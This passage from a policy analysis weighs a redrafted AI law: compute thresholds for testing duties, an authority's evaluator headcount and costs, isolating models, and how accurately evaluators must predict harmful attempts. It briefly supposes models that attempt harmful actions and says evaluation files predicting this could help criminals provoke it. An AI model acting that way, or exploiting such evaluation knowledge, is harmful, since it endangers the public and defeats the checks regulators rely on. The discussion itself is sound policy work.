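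Nobody knows what a model can do before testing it, and a small company may lack the means to test for every ability on the list. A compute threshold could still help by determining who must test instead of who must comply. Developers of smaller models might have to test only if they trained on the output of a covered model or if the authority asked them to. Some dangerous models would still go unnoticed. If a developer had already published the weights, isolating the model under paragraph 4 would not affect copies that others had downloaded.

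### The costs

The redraft would need a much larger authority than most countries have. Suppose it covers 30 models, and each takes four evaluators six weeks. That is 24 weeks of work per model and 720 in total. If an evaluator works 45 weeks a year, the authority needs

720 / 45 = 16 people,

almost half as many as the Commission's whole evaluation unit had in July 2026. If each model then gets three new versions a year that need the same check, it needs 64. The authority could check small updates less thoroughly, but someone would have to decide which updates are small.

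Developers would also face costs, which the largest could most easily afford. Dickinson could cite this as an example of a well-meant law that protects incumbents. Some useful models would also stay in isolation for months. A hospital might wait for a model that finds flaws in its software while attackers used another model whose developer had published it without any checks.

A file that lets an evaluator predict when a model will attempt something harmful would also help a criminal provoke that behavior. The authority would therefore have to protect these files about as carefully as developers protect their model weights, and could publish only summaries.

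Paragraph 2 is also uncertain, because it does not say how good the predictions must be. The legislature could require evaluators to foresee, say, 80% of harmful attempts, but nobody yet knows whether that is achievable or would be enough. The legislature could instead follow the approach of *From Principles to Rules*, letting the authority judge the first cases individually and requiring it to set a number once it has a year or two of results. Until then, a developer's lawyers often could not be sure whether its information was sufficient.
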